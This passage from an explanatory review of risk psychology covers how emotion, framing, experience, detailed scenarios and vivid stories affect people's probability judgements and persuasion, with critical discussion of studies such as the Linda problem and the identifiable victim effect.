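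*How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (Suter, Pachur and Hertwig, 2015) used 44 pairs of each kind, enough to fit prospect theory to each person's choices separately. Pachur and colleagues had used expected value as the rule that weighs probability, while Suter and colleagues used prospect theory, which allows the weights to be distorted. The table shows which rule best described people's choices.

| Experiment | Outcomes | Weighed probability | Ignored probability | Neither rule fitted |
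|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachur and colleagues, 40 people | Money | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| | Side effects | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Pachur and colleagues, 96 people | Money | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| | Side effects | 20% | 76% | 4% |
| Suter and colleagues, 42 people | Money | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| | Side effects | 29% | 31% | 40% |

In all three experiments, more people ignored probability when they chose between side effects. But the 76% in the second experiment probably overstates the neglect, because the only alternative rule was exact multiplication. Someone who weighed probabilities in a distorted way could easily be classified as ignoring them. When Pachur and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the pooled choices, it described the choices between side effects about as well as the minimax rule did.

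In the second of these experiments, people also clicked on boxes to reveal each outcome and probability. With money, they opened outcomes and probabilities equally often, about 5.6 and 5.5 times per choice. With side effects, they opened outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times. They paid less attention to probabilities than to outcomes, but people who meant to ignore probabilities would have had little reason to keep looking them up.

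The results therefore suggest that some people disregard the probability of a side effect, while others give it a distorted weight. Each rule fails to describe a large group of people. Among those who do weigh the probability, the distortion can be large. The average parameters that Suter and colleagues report imply a weight of about 0.15 for a 1% chance of losing money and about 0.54 for a 1% chance of a side effect. At 99%, the weights are 0.94 and 0.96. People varied so much that these averages may describe few of them well, but the pattern differs from the one for the imagined shock, because the small chance is heavily overweighted and the large chance still gets almost its full weight.

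Suter and colleagues also tested the objection about numbers by showing another 40 people each side effect with their own price beside it, which made no clear difference. When they then compared outcomes within each category, people were less sensitive to probability for the more upsetting money losses than for the less upsetting ones. This supports emotion as the explanation, rather than the difference between words and numbers, although the more upsetting losses were also much larger.

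Studies of other outcomes found effects in the same direction. *Money does not stink* reports that people were less sensitive to probabilities when gambling with unpleasant smells than with the money they would have paid to avoid those smells. *Feeling the numbers* (2014) gives a milder example, in which people responded less to the probability of winning a $100 voucher for a romantic dinner than to that of winning $100 towards an electricity bill.

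The main evidence on the other side is *A shocking experiment* (Berns, Capra and colleagues, 2007), in which 37 people chose between real electric shocks, one always stronger but less likely than the other. The researchers fitted Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula and got a median parameter of 0.685, almost exactly the 0.69 originally found for hypothetical money losses. With that parameter, a 1 in 6 chance has a weight of 0.23 and a 5 in 6 chance has a weight of 0.70. The curve from the imagined shocks would put both between 0.35 and 0.50.

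The lowest probability in this experiment was 1 in 6, so the results can't rule out a jump in the weight people give to much smaller chances. The participants had also been through 120 trials with these shocks before they made any choices, so they knew how each shock felt and how often it came, while Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants had to imagine both.

### "10 of every 100 patients"

Changing how a probability is written can also make an outcome easier to picture. In 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists another expert's assessment of a psychiatric patient, Mr Jones. Clinicians who read that 10 of every 100 patients like him would commit a violent act after discharge rated him as more dangerous than those who read that such patients had a 10% chance of doing so. When the risk was written as 20 of every 100, 41% of the clinicians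 refused to discharge him, compared with 21% when it was written as 20%.

The percentage and the frequency are equivalent, so professionals making a familiar kind of decision violated description invariance by responding to them differently. Slovic and his colleagues attributed this to imagery. In follow-up work, the percentage led people to imagine one man who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while the frequency made them think of violent patients. Kahneman gives a similar example about a vaccine. A "0.001% risk of permanent disability" sounds negligible, but reading that "one of 100,000 vaccinated children" will be permanently disabled makes people picture that child and pay little attention to the other 99,999.

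Imagery may not be the whole explanation. The phrase "10 of every 100" also presents the ten attacks as certain, with only the identity of the attackers unknown. A clinician who thinks of discharge as a policy for many patients could find ten certain attacks harder to accept than a small chance that one man will be violent. A rating of danger also doesn't show whether the clinicians thought violence was more likely or only found it more alarming.

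### Risks that people learn from experience

In nearly all of these experiments, people read the probabilities. Outside the laboratory, they often have to learn how common a harm is from experience, and when they do, they tend to give rare events too little weight.

In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues found that people were less likely to protect themselves from a rare large loss when they learned about it from experience than when they read its probability. Some people read a description of two options. Others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it produced, before making one choice that counted. In one problem, the options were a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss was the choice of 64% of those who read the description, compared with 28% of those who had pressed the buttons.

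Much of the difference arises because people stop looking too soon. The typical participant pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button. With seven presses, there is a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 10% probability. Many people therefore had no reason to think that the large loss existed. Similarly, if 5% of people who take a vaccine have an adverse event, someone who judges it by ten friends who took it has a 60% chance of seeing no adverse events.

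Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig confirmed the gap in a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause. A gap remained even when people had seen outcomes in almost exactly their true proportions, so they may also weight experienced probabilities differently from described ones. The size of the gap depended on the type of problem, and signs of different weighting appeared when people chose between a safe option and a risky one.

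Experience can lead people to overestimate a rare risk as well as underestimate it, because a small sample can contain too many bad outcomes or too few. A person who sees the large loss once in seven presses has seen it 14% of the time, although its true rate is 10%. Most people who live near a volcano or a chemical plant have never seen a disaster there and may worry too little, while the few who have lived through one may worry too much.

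## Why can a more detailed scenario seem more likely?

Adding detail to a scenario can make people judge it more probable, because a cause or a motive makes the outcome easier to imagine and explain. But each added detail must also be true, so the detailed scenario can never be more probable than the outcome alone. This effect is different from giving a stated probability too much weight.

This is the conjunction rule. For any two events A and B,

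P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. If a valley floods in five years out of 100, and an earthquake causes the flood in two of those years, the yearly chance of a flood is 5% and the yearly chance of a flood caused by an earthquake is 2%. Nobody needs to know the true figures to apply the rule. Someone who puts the earthquake flood at 6% and any flood at 5% has made a mistake, whatever the geology of the valley. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

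Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested the rule on forecasts for the following year. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students about floods. In July they asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about politics and oil. Some judged an outcome alone, and others judged it together with a possible cause.

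| Who judged it | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

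The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the effect of a few high answers when many are close to zero. All three differences were statistically significant. The forecasters' estimate for the invasion and the diplomatic break was more than three times the other group's estimate for the break alone, although many of the forecasters used scenarios in their work.

No individual forecaster broke the rule, because each saw only one version. The mention of Poland may also have usefully reminded some of them that an invasion was possible. A forecaster who had not thought of an invasion could sensibly consider a diplomatic break more likely after reading about one, and in that case the group that overlooked Poland made the mistake. The two typical estimates can't both be right, but the experiment does not show which was wrong. The smaller effect for oil fits the idea of a reminder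 because, as Tversky and Kahneman point out, a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a rise in prices.

### Did people misread the question?

Most of the debate about the conjunction fallacy concerns another problem from the same paper. It describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a description or stereotype. When they described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

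One objection is that readers who see the two options together may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. The two options would then describe separate groups, and the conjunction rule would not apply. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes the reply that most bank tellers are probably not active feminists, even if they once demonstrated against nuclear power, so "bank teller" should still rank first. That reply is not decisive, because a reader could reasonably think that most tellers with Linda's history would be active feminists.

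The experiments answer the objection better. When the option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Practising doctors made the same error when they judged which symptoms were likely in a patient with a blood clot in the lung, and in similar cases. On average, 91% of their rankings rated a combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Afterwards, 60 of 62 doctors confirmed that they had taken each symptom to be one of those the patient had, rather than the only one. The objection also does not apply to the forecasting studies, where nobody saw the two versions side by side.

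Another objection is that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary speech, and a story with a motive often is more plausible. Tversky and Kahneman therefore ran a version that avoided the word. Students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces (G) and two red ones (R). One option was RGRRR and another was GRGRRR, the same sequence with an extra G in front. The shorter sequence is the better bet because it appears whenever the longer one does. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one, apparently because its share of greens was closer to what they expected from the die.

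A more serious worry about the forecasting studies is that some people may have answered a conditional question. Asked about an invasion of Poland and a diplomatic break, they may have estimated how likely the break would be if Russia did invade, which is a much higher probability. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people were still answering the question they were asked, but that this higher probability raised their estimates. A question about a health survey provided some evidence for this. Students who made the conjunction error estimated on average that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Another group estimated that 59% of the men over 55 had had one. If the first group had simply answered the conditional question, the two averages should have been similar.

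They did not run this check on the forecasts, where it would have mattered more. Suppose that just under a quarter of the forecasters misread the question and answered 25%, while the rest gave the 0.14% that was typical for the break alone. The geometric mean would still be 0.47%. The forecasts are therefore good evidence that adding a cause can raise the number people report, but weaker evidence about how many people misjudged the combined event.

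People make fewer conjunction errors when the wording helps them picture one group inside another. In the health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question described 100 men and asked how many fell into each group, the error rate dropped to 25%, and to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Training in statistics also helped, at least when people could compare the two statements directly. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error when they rated the statements about Linda.

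The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that asking about frequencies makes the effect disappear, and that much of what remains comes from ambiguous wording. The phrase "bank tellers and feminists", for example, can mean everyone in either group. He and Kahneman tested their disagreement in a joint experiment with Barbara Mellers, published in 2001. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 1,032 people, after registering their plans. The effect appeared for Linda even though the questions asked for frequencies, and clearer wording did not remove it. It did not appear for a second character, James. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in the organisation's replication atlas, therefore lists the outcome as mixed.

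The effect is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding given the result for Linda, but the result for James suggests that not every detailed description will produce it. The replication used personality sketches, so it supports the findings about floods and diplomacy only indirectly.

### Events that come easily to mind

Linda's description makes her resemble a feminist, but an earthquake does not resemble a flood in that way. Mentioning an earthquake more plausibly works by bringing a flood to mind. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman gave the name "availability" to judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This is often useful, because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones. It causes errors when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

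Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7. Every word in the first group also belongs to the second, but "ing" is a much better memory cue. When students had a minute to list such words, they produced an average of 6.4 for the first pattern and 2.9 for the second.

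Availability may also distort people's beliefs about causes of death. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occurred in the United States. People judged that accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, although disease killed about 15 times as many. They greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, and underestimated deaths from diabetes and stomach cancer.

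Part of this pattern arises because people who are unsure of a number tend to avoid extreme answers. They will therefore overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, even if no cause is more memorable than another. But this tendency would not change the order of the causes, and people wrongly ranked homicide above diabetes. Murders are more memorable than deaths from diabetes and get more newspaper coverage. The wrong ranking therefore supports availability as an explanation but does not prove it, because the study did not vary what people had read or remembered.

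Some experiments vary what comes to mind by asking people to imagine different outcomes. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. His results, published in 1978, showed that each group tended to consider the victory it had imagined more likely than the other group did. Imagining a victory probably also made people think of reasons for it, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the mental picture from the effect of those reasons.

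Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested ease of imagination more directly in 1985. They told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. For some students, the symptoms were easy to imagine: low energy, muscle aches and bad headaches. For others, the symptoms were harder to imagine and included a vague sense of disorientation and an inflamed liver. Some students only read about the disease, while others imagined catching it and living with it for three weeks.

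Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, but imagining the difficult ones made them think it less likely than if they had only read the description. Thinking about an event therefore does not always make it seem more probable. People seem to treat difficulty in picturing something as a sign that it will not happen, so a description of an unfamiliar danger could lower readers' estimates of its likelihood if they try to imagine it and fail.

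### Naming the parts of an event

People can also raise their estimate of an event when someone lists the ways it could happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a theory of this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which stands for the strength of the evidence a person can muster for it. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

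P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

If A covers the same possibilities as "A₁ or A₂", and the two parts do not overlap, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Naming the parts can add support because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes them take each one more seriously.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person is judging whether a bridge will have to close next year. "The bridge will close" has a support of 2 and "the bridge will stay open" has a support of 8, so the judged probability of closure is 2/10, or 20%. Now someone divides closure into flood damage, a collision with a ship, and any other reason. If these have supports of 1, 1 and 2, the total is 4, and the judged probability rises to 4/12, or 33%, even though the person has learned nothing about the bridge. If closure were left undivided and naming different ways for the bridge to stay open raised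 the support for that outcome from 8 to 12, the judged probability of closure would fall to 2/14, or 14%.

The experiments confirmed the main predictions. In one, students put the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When students estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, the average estimates added up to 73%. In general, people's estimates add up to about 100% for two possibilities and to more than 100% for several. The excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies, much as conjunction errors became rarer when students counted men out of 100.

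Support theory allows for the conjunction fallacy but does not require it. Its inequality compares support for the whole with the total support for its parts, so it does not determine whether "a flood caused by an earthquake" will get more support than "a flood", or only more than a person would give that possibility without the reminder.

In *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found a similar pattern in what people were willing to pay for life insurance on a flight. On average, people offered about $14 for a policy that would pay out only if they died in an act of terrorism, and about $12 for one that would pay out if they died for any reason. The second policy covers everything the first one covers and more, so nobody should value it less. The gap is only $2, but the terrorism policy should have been worth far less than the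 other.

However, the price people would pay doesn't directly measure how likely they think an attack is. The word "terrorism" may have made an attack seem more likely, or it may have frightened people into paying more to insure against the same small chance. The purchases were also hypothetical, although the paper gives examples from insurance markets that suggest similar effects in real purchases.

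The market for terrorism insurance later changed in a way that looks similar. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, explain that before September 11, 2001, standard American commercial policies covered damage from any cause they did not specifically exclude. They did not exclude terrorism, so businesses had cover against it for almost nothing. After the attacks, insurers excluded terrorism and either sold cover for it separately at very high prices or did not offer it. Insurers had lost about $40 billion in the attacks and learned that a single event could produce claims from many customers at once. This gave them good reason to raise their prices, so the change is weak evidence that naming a cause affects judgements of risk.

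### Scenario exercises

Some consultants try to cure overconfidence by asking people to imagine detailed futures. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's account of the method, quoted in Econlib (2006), clients "imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would" and write full stories about the forces that could lead to each one. The exercise sounds sensible, because a person who has only one future in mind will probably be too sure of it.

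Tetlock tested how imagining scenarios affects political experts' judgements of likelihood, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, especially if it involved change rather than more of the same. After experts imagined several scenarios, the probabilities they gave could add up to well over 100%, even though only one of the scenarios could come true. Adding detail to the scenarios made this problem worse.

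The effect was strongest among the people who were otherwise the best forecasters. Tetlock called them foxes, open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. He called people who interpret everything through one big theory hedgehogs. Foxes took each new scenario more seriously and raised its probability without lowering the others enough. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had given during the exercise.

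When the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100%, at least one is too high, but the forecaster may still have learned something. Suppose someone gives three competing outcomes 70%, 20% and 10% before a scenario exercise, and 70%, 50% and 30% after it. Dividing the new figures by their total of 150% gives 47%, 33% and 20%. These could be better estimates than the original ones if the forecaster had been neglecting the two less likely outcomes. However, LeCompte reports that Tetlock's limited evidence on accuracy pointed the other way, with scenario exercises making forecasts somewhat worse, particularly those of foxes.

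### Ten likely steps

A long scenario can be improbable even if each step in it is likely. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of them necessary, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that the whole plan works is

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. With a 90% chance at each step it would be 35%, and with 95% it would be 60%. People tend not to lower their estimates this much. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier studies in which people overestimated the probability of combined events compared with the product of the separate probabilities. They also warn that people who judge by scenarios will favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. The success of this plan is an outcome of the first kind, and its failure is one of the second. A planner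 may see ten probable successes and find it hard to picture any one failure, although the plan has an 89% chance of failing somewhere.

Critics of a scenario can make the opposite error by multiplying probabilities that do not belong together. The formula for two steps is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and longer chains follow the same pattern. Each later probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If a critic instead estimates each step separately and multiplies the results, the answer is correct only if the steps are independent.

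They seldom are, because the same things often help or hinder several steps. Suppose there is an even chance that the managers of the plan are competent. Under competent managers each step has a 95% chance of success, and under incompetent ones it has a 65% chance. Seen separately, each step still has an 80% chance, the average of the two. But the chance that all ten succeed is

0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.299 + 0.007 = 0.306,

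or about 31%, nearly three times the critic's 11%. Each success is evidence that the managers are competent, so the later steps become more likely as the plan proceeds. In other cases, success at one step can make another less likely, for instance by using up money that both need. If all a critic knows is that each of ten steps has an 80% chance when considered separately, the chance of completing all ten could be anything from zero to 80%.

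In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2%. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won the nomination. One result can't show that 2% was too low, but using the same chance for every stage is a clear weakness. A candidate who has survived four stages that commentators expected to finish him is probably stronger than they thought, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be higher than it seemed at the start.

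Splitting a scenario into more steps also gives a critic more chances to assign a probability that is too low. If five steps in a ten-step scenario are almost certain to follow from the others, each should have a probability close to 100%. A critic who gives each of them 80% to be cautious multiplies the scenario's probability by 0.8⁵, or about a third, when the factor should be close to 1.

Even a correct calculation gives only the probability of that particular chain of events. The outcome may also come about in other ways. If five independent routes lead to the same result, each with an 11% chance, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

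1 − 0.89⁵ ≈ 0.44,

or 44%. Someone who shows that one detailed account of a disaster is improbable has therefore shown little about the disaster itself, unless the account covers most of the ways it could happen.

No one can list every route to a loss, and insurers who cover losses from any cause have this problem all the time. Kunreuther and Pauly describe a method insurers could use, although there is no evidence that they do. An insurer would first estimate the chance of paying for losses from the causes it can identify, then add a separate allowance for all the others, based on past claims from causes that were not on its list. The allowance can be wrong if past claims are a poor guide to future ones. The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center caused $725 million in insured damage, less than a fiftieth of the insured damage from the 2001 attacks.

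## Are stories more persuasive than statistics?

On average, a message built around one person's story persuades people about as well as one built around a statistic, although many advertisers, health campaigners and charities assume that stories work better. Vivid words and pictures seem to give a message a small advantage, but the plainer version often does just as well and sometimes better.

### Why people expect vivid messages to work

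In 1980 Nisbett and Ross argued that vivid information influences people's judgements more than dull information does, partly because people remember it better. Two years later Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and called the effect "weak if existent at all" (quoted by Blondé and Girandola). In *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986), Kisielius and Sternthal agreed that vividness often had no effect on attitudes, and added that it could make them either more or less favourable.

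Rebecca Collins, Taylor and colleagues suggested in 1988 that the persuasive effect of vividness was an illusion. In two experiments, people judged a vivid message to be more persuasive than a dull one, but it did not change their own attitudes any more than the dull one did. A charity that asks a focus group which of two posters is more convincing could therefore pick the vivid one and gain nothing. The experiments are better evidence that people overestimate the effect of vividness than that it has no effect. Blondé and Girandola list a result from this work with a d of −0.11 and a margin of error of about 0.7 either way, based on only 33 students, which is too few to detect a modest benefit.

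Vividness can also make a message less persuasive. In a 1993 experiment by Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly, 171 students heard an editorial in either concrete or abstract language, and those who heard the concrete version agreed with it less (d = −0.46). Frey and Eagly thought the colourful details had distracted listeners from the argument. Kisielius and Sternthal had proposed instead that vivid material leads people to think more about the subject, and that those thoughts can be unfavourable. For example, a vivid description of a holiday resort might remind some readers of sunburn rather than sunshine.

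### What the vividness average includes

Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments and found an average effect (d) of 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions. They report 7,575 participants, but this is the sum of the 4,468 people whose attitudes were measured and the 3,107 whose intentions were measured. Seventeen of the experiments measured both, so the total counts many people twice.

The averages depend heavily on a few extreme results. One experiment had an effect of 2.22 on intentions, and another had one of 1.82 on attitudes. Without the outliers, the averages fall to 0.22 for intentions and 0.17 for attitudes. Both effects remain statistically significant, and Blondé and Girandola describe their findings as unchanged, but the effects are little more than half their original size. With a d of 0.17, a randomly chosen person from the vivid group would have a more favourable attitude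 than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 55% of the time.

Even the lower figures may be too high, because some null results are missing from the meta-analysis. When Blondé and Girandola plotted the effects against the size of the studies, the small studies lay mostly on one side of the average, a typical sign of publication bias. They then ran a formal test, got p-values of 0.07 and 0.09, and concluded that publication bias was unlikely. That conclusion is too strong, because a test on a few dozen varied studies can easily miss a real bias, and these p-values only just missed the usual threshold.

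The average is also hard to interpret because it combines experiments that made messages vivid in 12 different ways. Testimonials had larger effects on intentions than the other methods did, and concrete wording had smaller ones. Blondé and Girandola acknowledge that these methods may work through different psychological processes. An average that includes testimonials for consumer products therefore gives little guidance on whether to add a photograph to a flood warning.

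In the meta-analysis, 19 of the 37 experiments that measured attitudes were about commercial subjects and 15 were about health. Vividness improved attitudes more when the subject was positive, such as something to buy, than when it was negative, such as a disease, with a difference of about 0.41 in d. The average effect on attitudes therefore probably overstates how much vivid wording helps a warning. The meta-analysis also covers only attitudes and intentions. A vivid leaflet could make people dislike smoking without changing their estimate of how many smokers get lung cancer.

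If vividness works through availability, as Nisbett and Ross supposed, people should be more influenced by vivid material when they remember more of it. Blondé and Girandola found larger effects in studies where people recalled more of the message, but only eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions had measured recall. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results. In one from 1980, vivid information affected people's judgements only after a delay, when they had to rely on memory. In another, by Jonathan Shedler and Melvin Manis, photographs made arguments easier to recall and also changed people's judgements, but the better recall did not explain the change.

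### Stories compared with statistics

Stories and statistics differ in more than vividness, so researchers have also run experiments that compare the two directly. Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss published an early meta-analysis of these experiments in 1997. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed their data as part of a much larger review. Three later meta-analyses cover a range of subjects: *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs and colleagues, 2015), *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) and *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (Xu, 2022). A fourth, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), covers only messages about the environment.

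| Meta-analysis | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Preiss, as reanalysed by O'Keefe and Hoeken | 16 comparisons with 1,836 people | Statistics slightly ahead (r = 0.044), but the difference could be chance |
| Zebregs and colleagues | Beliefs, attitudes and intentions separately | Statistics ahead for beliefs and attitudes, stories ahead for intentions |
| Freling and colleagues | 61 papers, compared by how emotionally involving the issue was | Stories ahead when involvement was high, statistics ahead when it was low |
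| Xu | 65 comparisons with 13,113 people | No reliable difference (r = 0.016) |
| *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* | Environmental messages | Stories increased perceived risk and intentions to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on the circumstances |

The overall averages agree quite well. Xu's is the more precise, and its 95% confidence interval, from −0.014 to 0.045, rules out an average advantage of any practical size for either kind of evidence. The disagreements are about whether stories have a real advantage in some conditions and statistics in others, with these advantages averaging out to nearly zero.

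The results may be mixed because researchers measured different things. Zebregs and colleagues argue that statistics have more effect on beliefs and attitudes, which depend mainly on reasoning, while stories have more effect on intentions, which depend more on feeling. If so, a leaflet with a patient's story might persuade more people to book an appointment, while one with a statistic might leave them better informed about the disease. But this is an after-the-fact explanation, and O'Keefe has found that persuasion experiments generally give similar average effects whichever of these outcomes they measure.

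Freling and colleagues found that stories were more influential than statistics when the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or the reader was personally affected, and that the reverse held for mild threats, issues other than health, and consequences for other people. A review that combined equal numbers of both kinds of study could therefore show no overall difference. This pattern would matter for risk communication because people have most to lose from a bad decision when a threat to their health is severe.

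Xu's results support this only in part. Stories had an advantage in health messages about prevention, and in health studies whose participants were not students. But for health messages as a whole, where Freling and colleagues' results would lead us to expect an advantage for stories, stories and statistics did not differ significantly. These comparisons are also weaker than the original experiments, which assigned people at random to a story or a statistic, because nobody assigned the studies at random to severe or mild threats. Studies of severe threats may also use better stories, older participants or weaker statistics, and any of these could produce the difference.

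How persuasive a story seems also depends on what it is compared with. In a separate analysis of 34 comparisons between narrative and non-narrative messages, which need not contain a statistic, O'Keefe and Hoeken found a small average advantage for narratives (r = 0.067). They excluded a well-known meta-analysis that compared stories with irrelevant messages or no message. Its results can show that a story persuades people, but not that it persuades them more than another way of making the same case. A campaign's success with a moving story is therefore no evidence that a table of figures would have failed.

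A difference of almost zero in persuasiveness doesn't show that people weigh stories and statistics correctly. If one patient's story about a reaction changes people's minds as much as the results of a large trial, it has more influence than a single case can justify as evidence of how common the reaction is. Some of that influence may be deserved, because the story also shows what the reaction is like, but experiments that measure only overall persuasion can't separate the deserved influence from narrative bias.

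### The identifiable victim effect

Charity appeals are a good place to look for a strong effect because researchers can measure donations as well as opinions. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a specific person than to people known only through statistics. In 1987 the public sent over $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. Charities find it much harder to raise money to prevent deaths among people no one can yet name.

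In the first of four experiments in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, then gave each of them a letter inviting them to donate any of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some letters contained statistics, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi. Others had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl in Mali. People who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, while those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

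Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. After the lesson, the average donation was $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistical appeal. The lesson made people more consistent only by reducing what they gave to Rokia. In another experiment, with 159 people, the average was $2.38 for Rokia alone and $1.14 for the statistics alone. Adding the statistics to the letter about Rokia lowered the average donation by almost a dollar, to $1.43.

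Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for an individual without creating any for a statistic. In their test, 165 people either did calculations or described their feelings about words such as "baby" before reading an appeal. People gave more to Rokia after describing their feelings than after doing calculations, while donations to the statistical appeal did not differ reliably. But no group did a neutral task, so we can't tell whether doing calculations reduced donations or describing feelings increased them.

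The evidence that sympathy was the cause was also weak. In the first experiment, people rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the two appeals. The ratings did correlate more strongly with donations among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (r = 0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39). But each group had only about 30 people, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

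The two letters also differed in several ways. One had a name, a photograph and a single beneficiary, while the other described problems so large that five dollars could seem pointless. An earlier field experiment by Small and Loewenstein isolated one of these differences by asking people to help pay for a house for a needy family that either "has been selected" or "will be selected". People were told nothing about the family, but they gave more when it had already been selected. This suggests that identifiability can matter even without vivid details.

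Later work has found a much smaller effect or none. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an average effect of r = 0.05. The effect seemed reliable mainly in favourable conditions, such as a request for money with a photograph of one poor child. One study supplied 12,802 participants, about four fifths of the total, and found an effect of almost exactly zero (r = 0.004). It influenced the average much less than its size suggests, because the method allows for the true effect to vary between studies, which limits the weight of any single study.

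Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed those 41 results and found signs of publication bias. Their corrected average was r = 0.002, and they calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that their method can underestimate a small but real effect because it averages over several models, including one in which the effect is exactly zero. An estimate near zero from this method is not enough to show that the effect doesn't exist.

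Maier and colleagues' new experiment, which repeated the work of Small and colleagues, does not depend on that correction. The type of appeal explained none of the variation in donations, to three decimal places, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.3%. In the original experiment, the type of appeal had explained 6%. This failure to replicate is serious because the appeal for Rokia matches the favourable conditions in Lee and Feeley's analysis almost perfectly.

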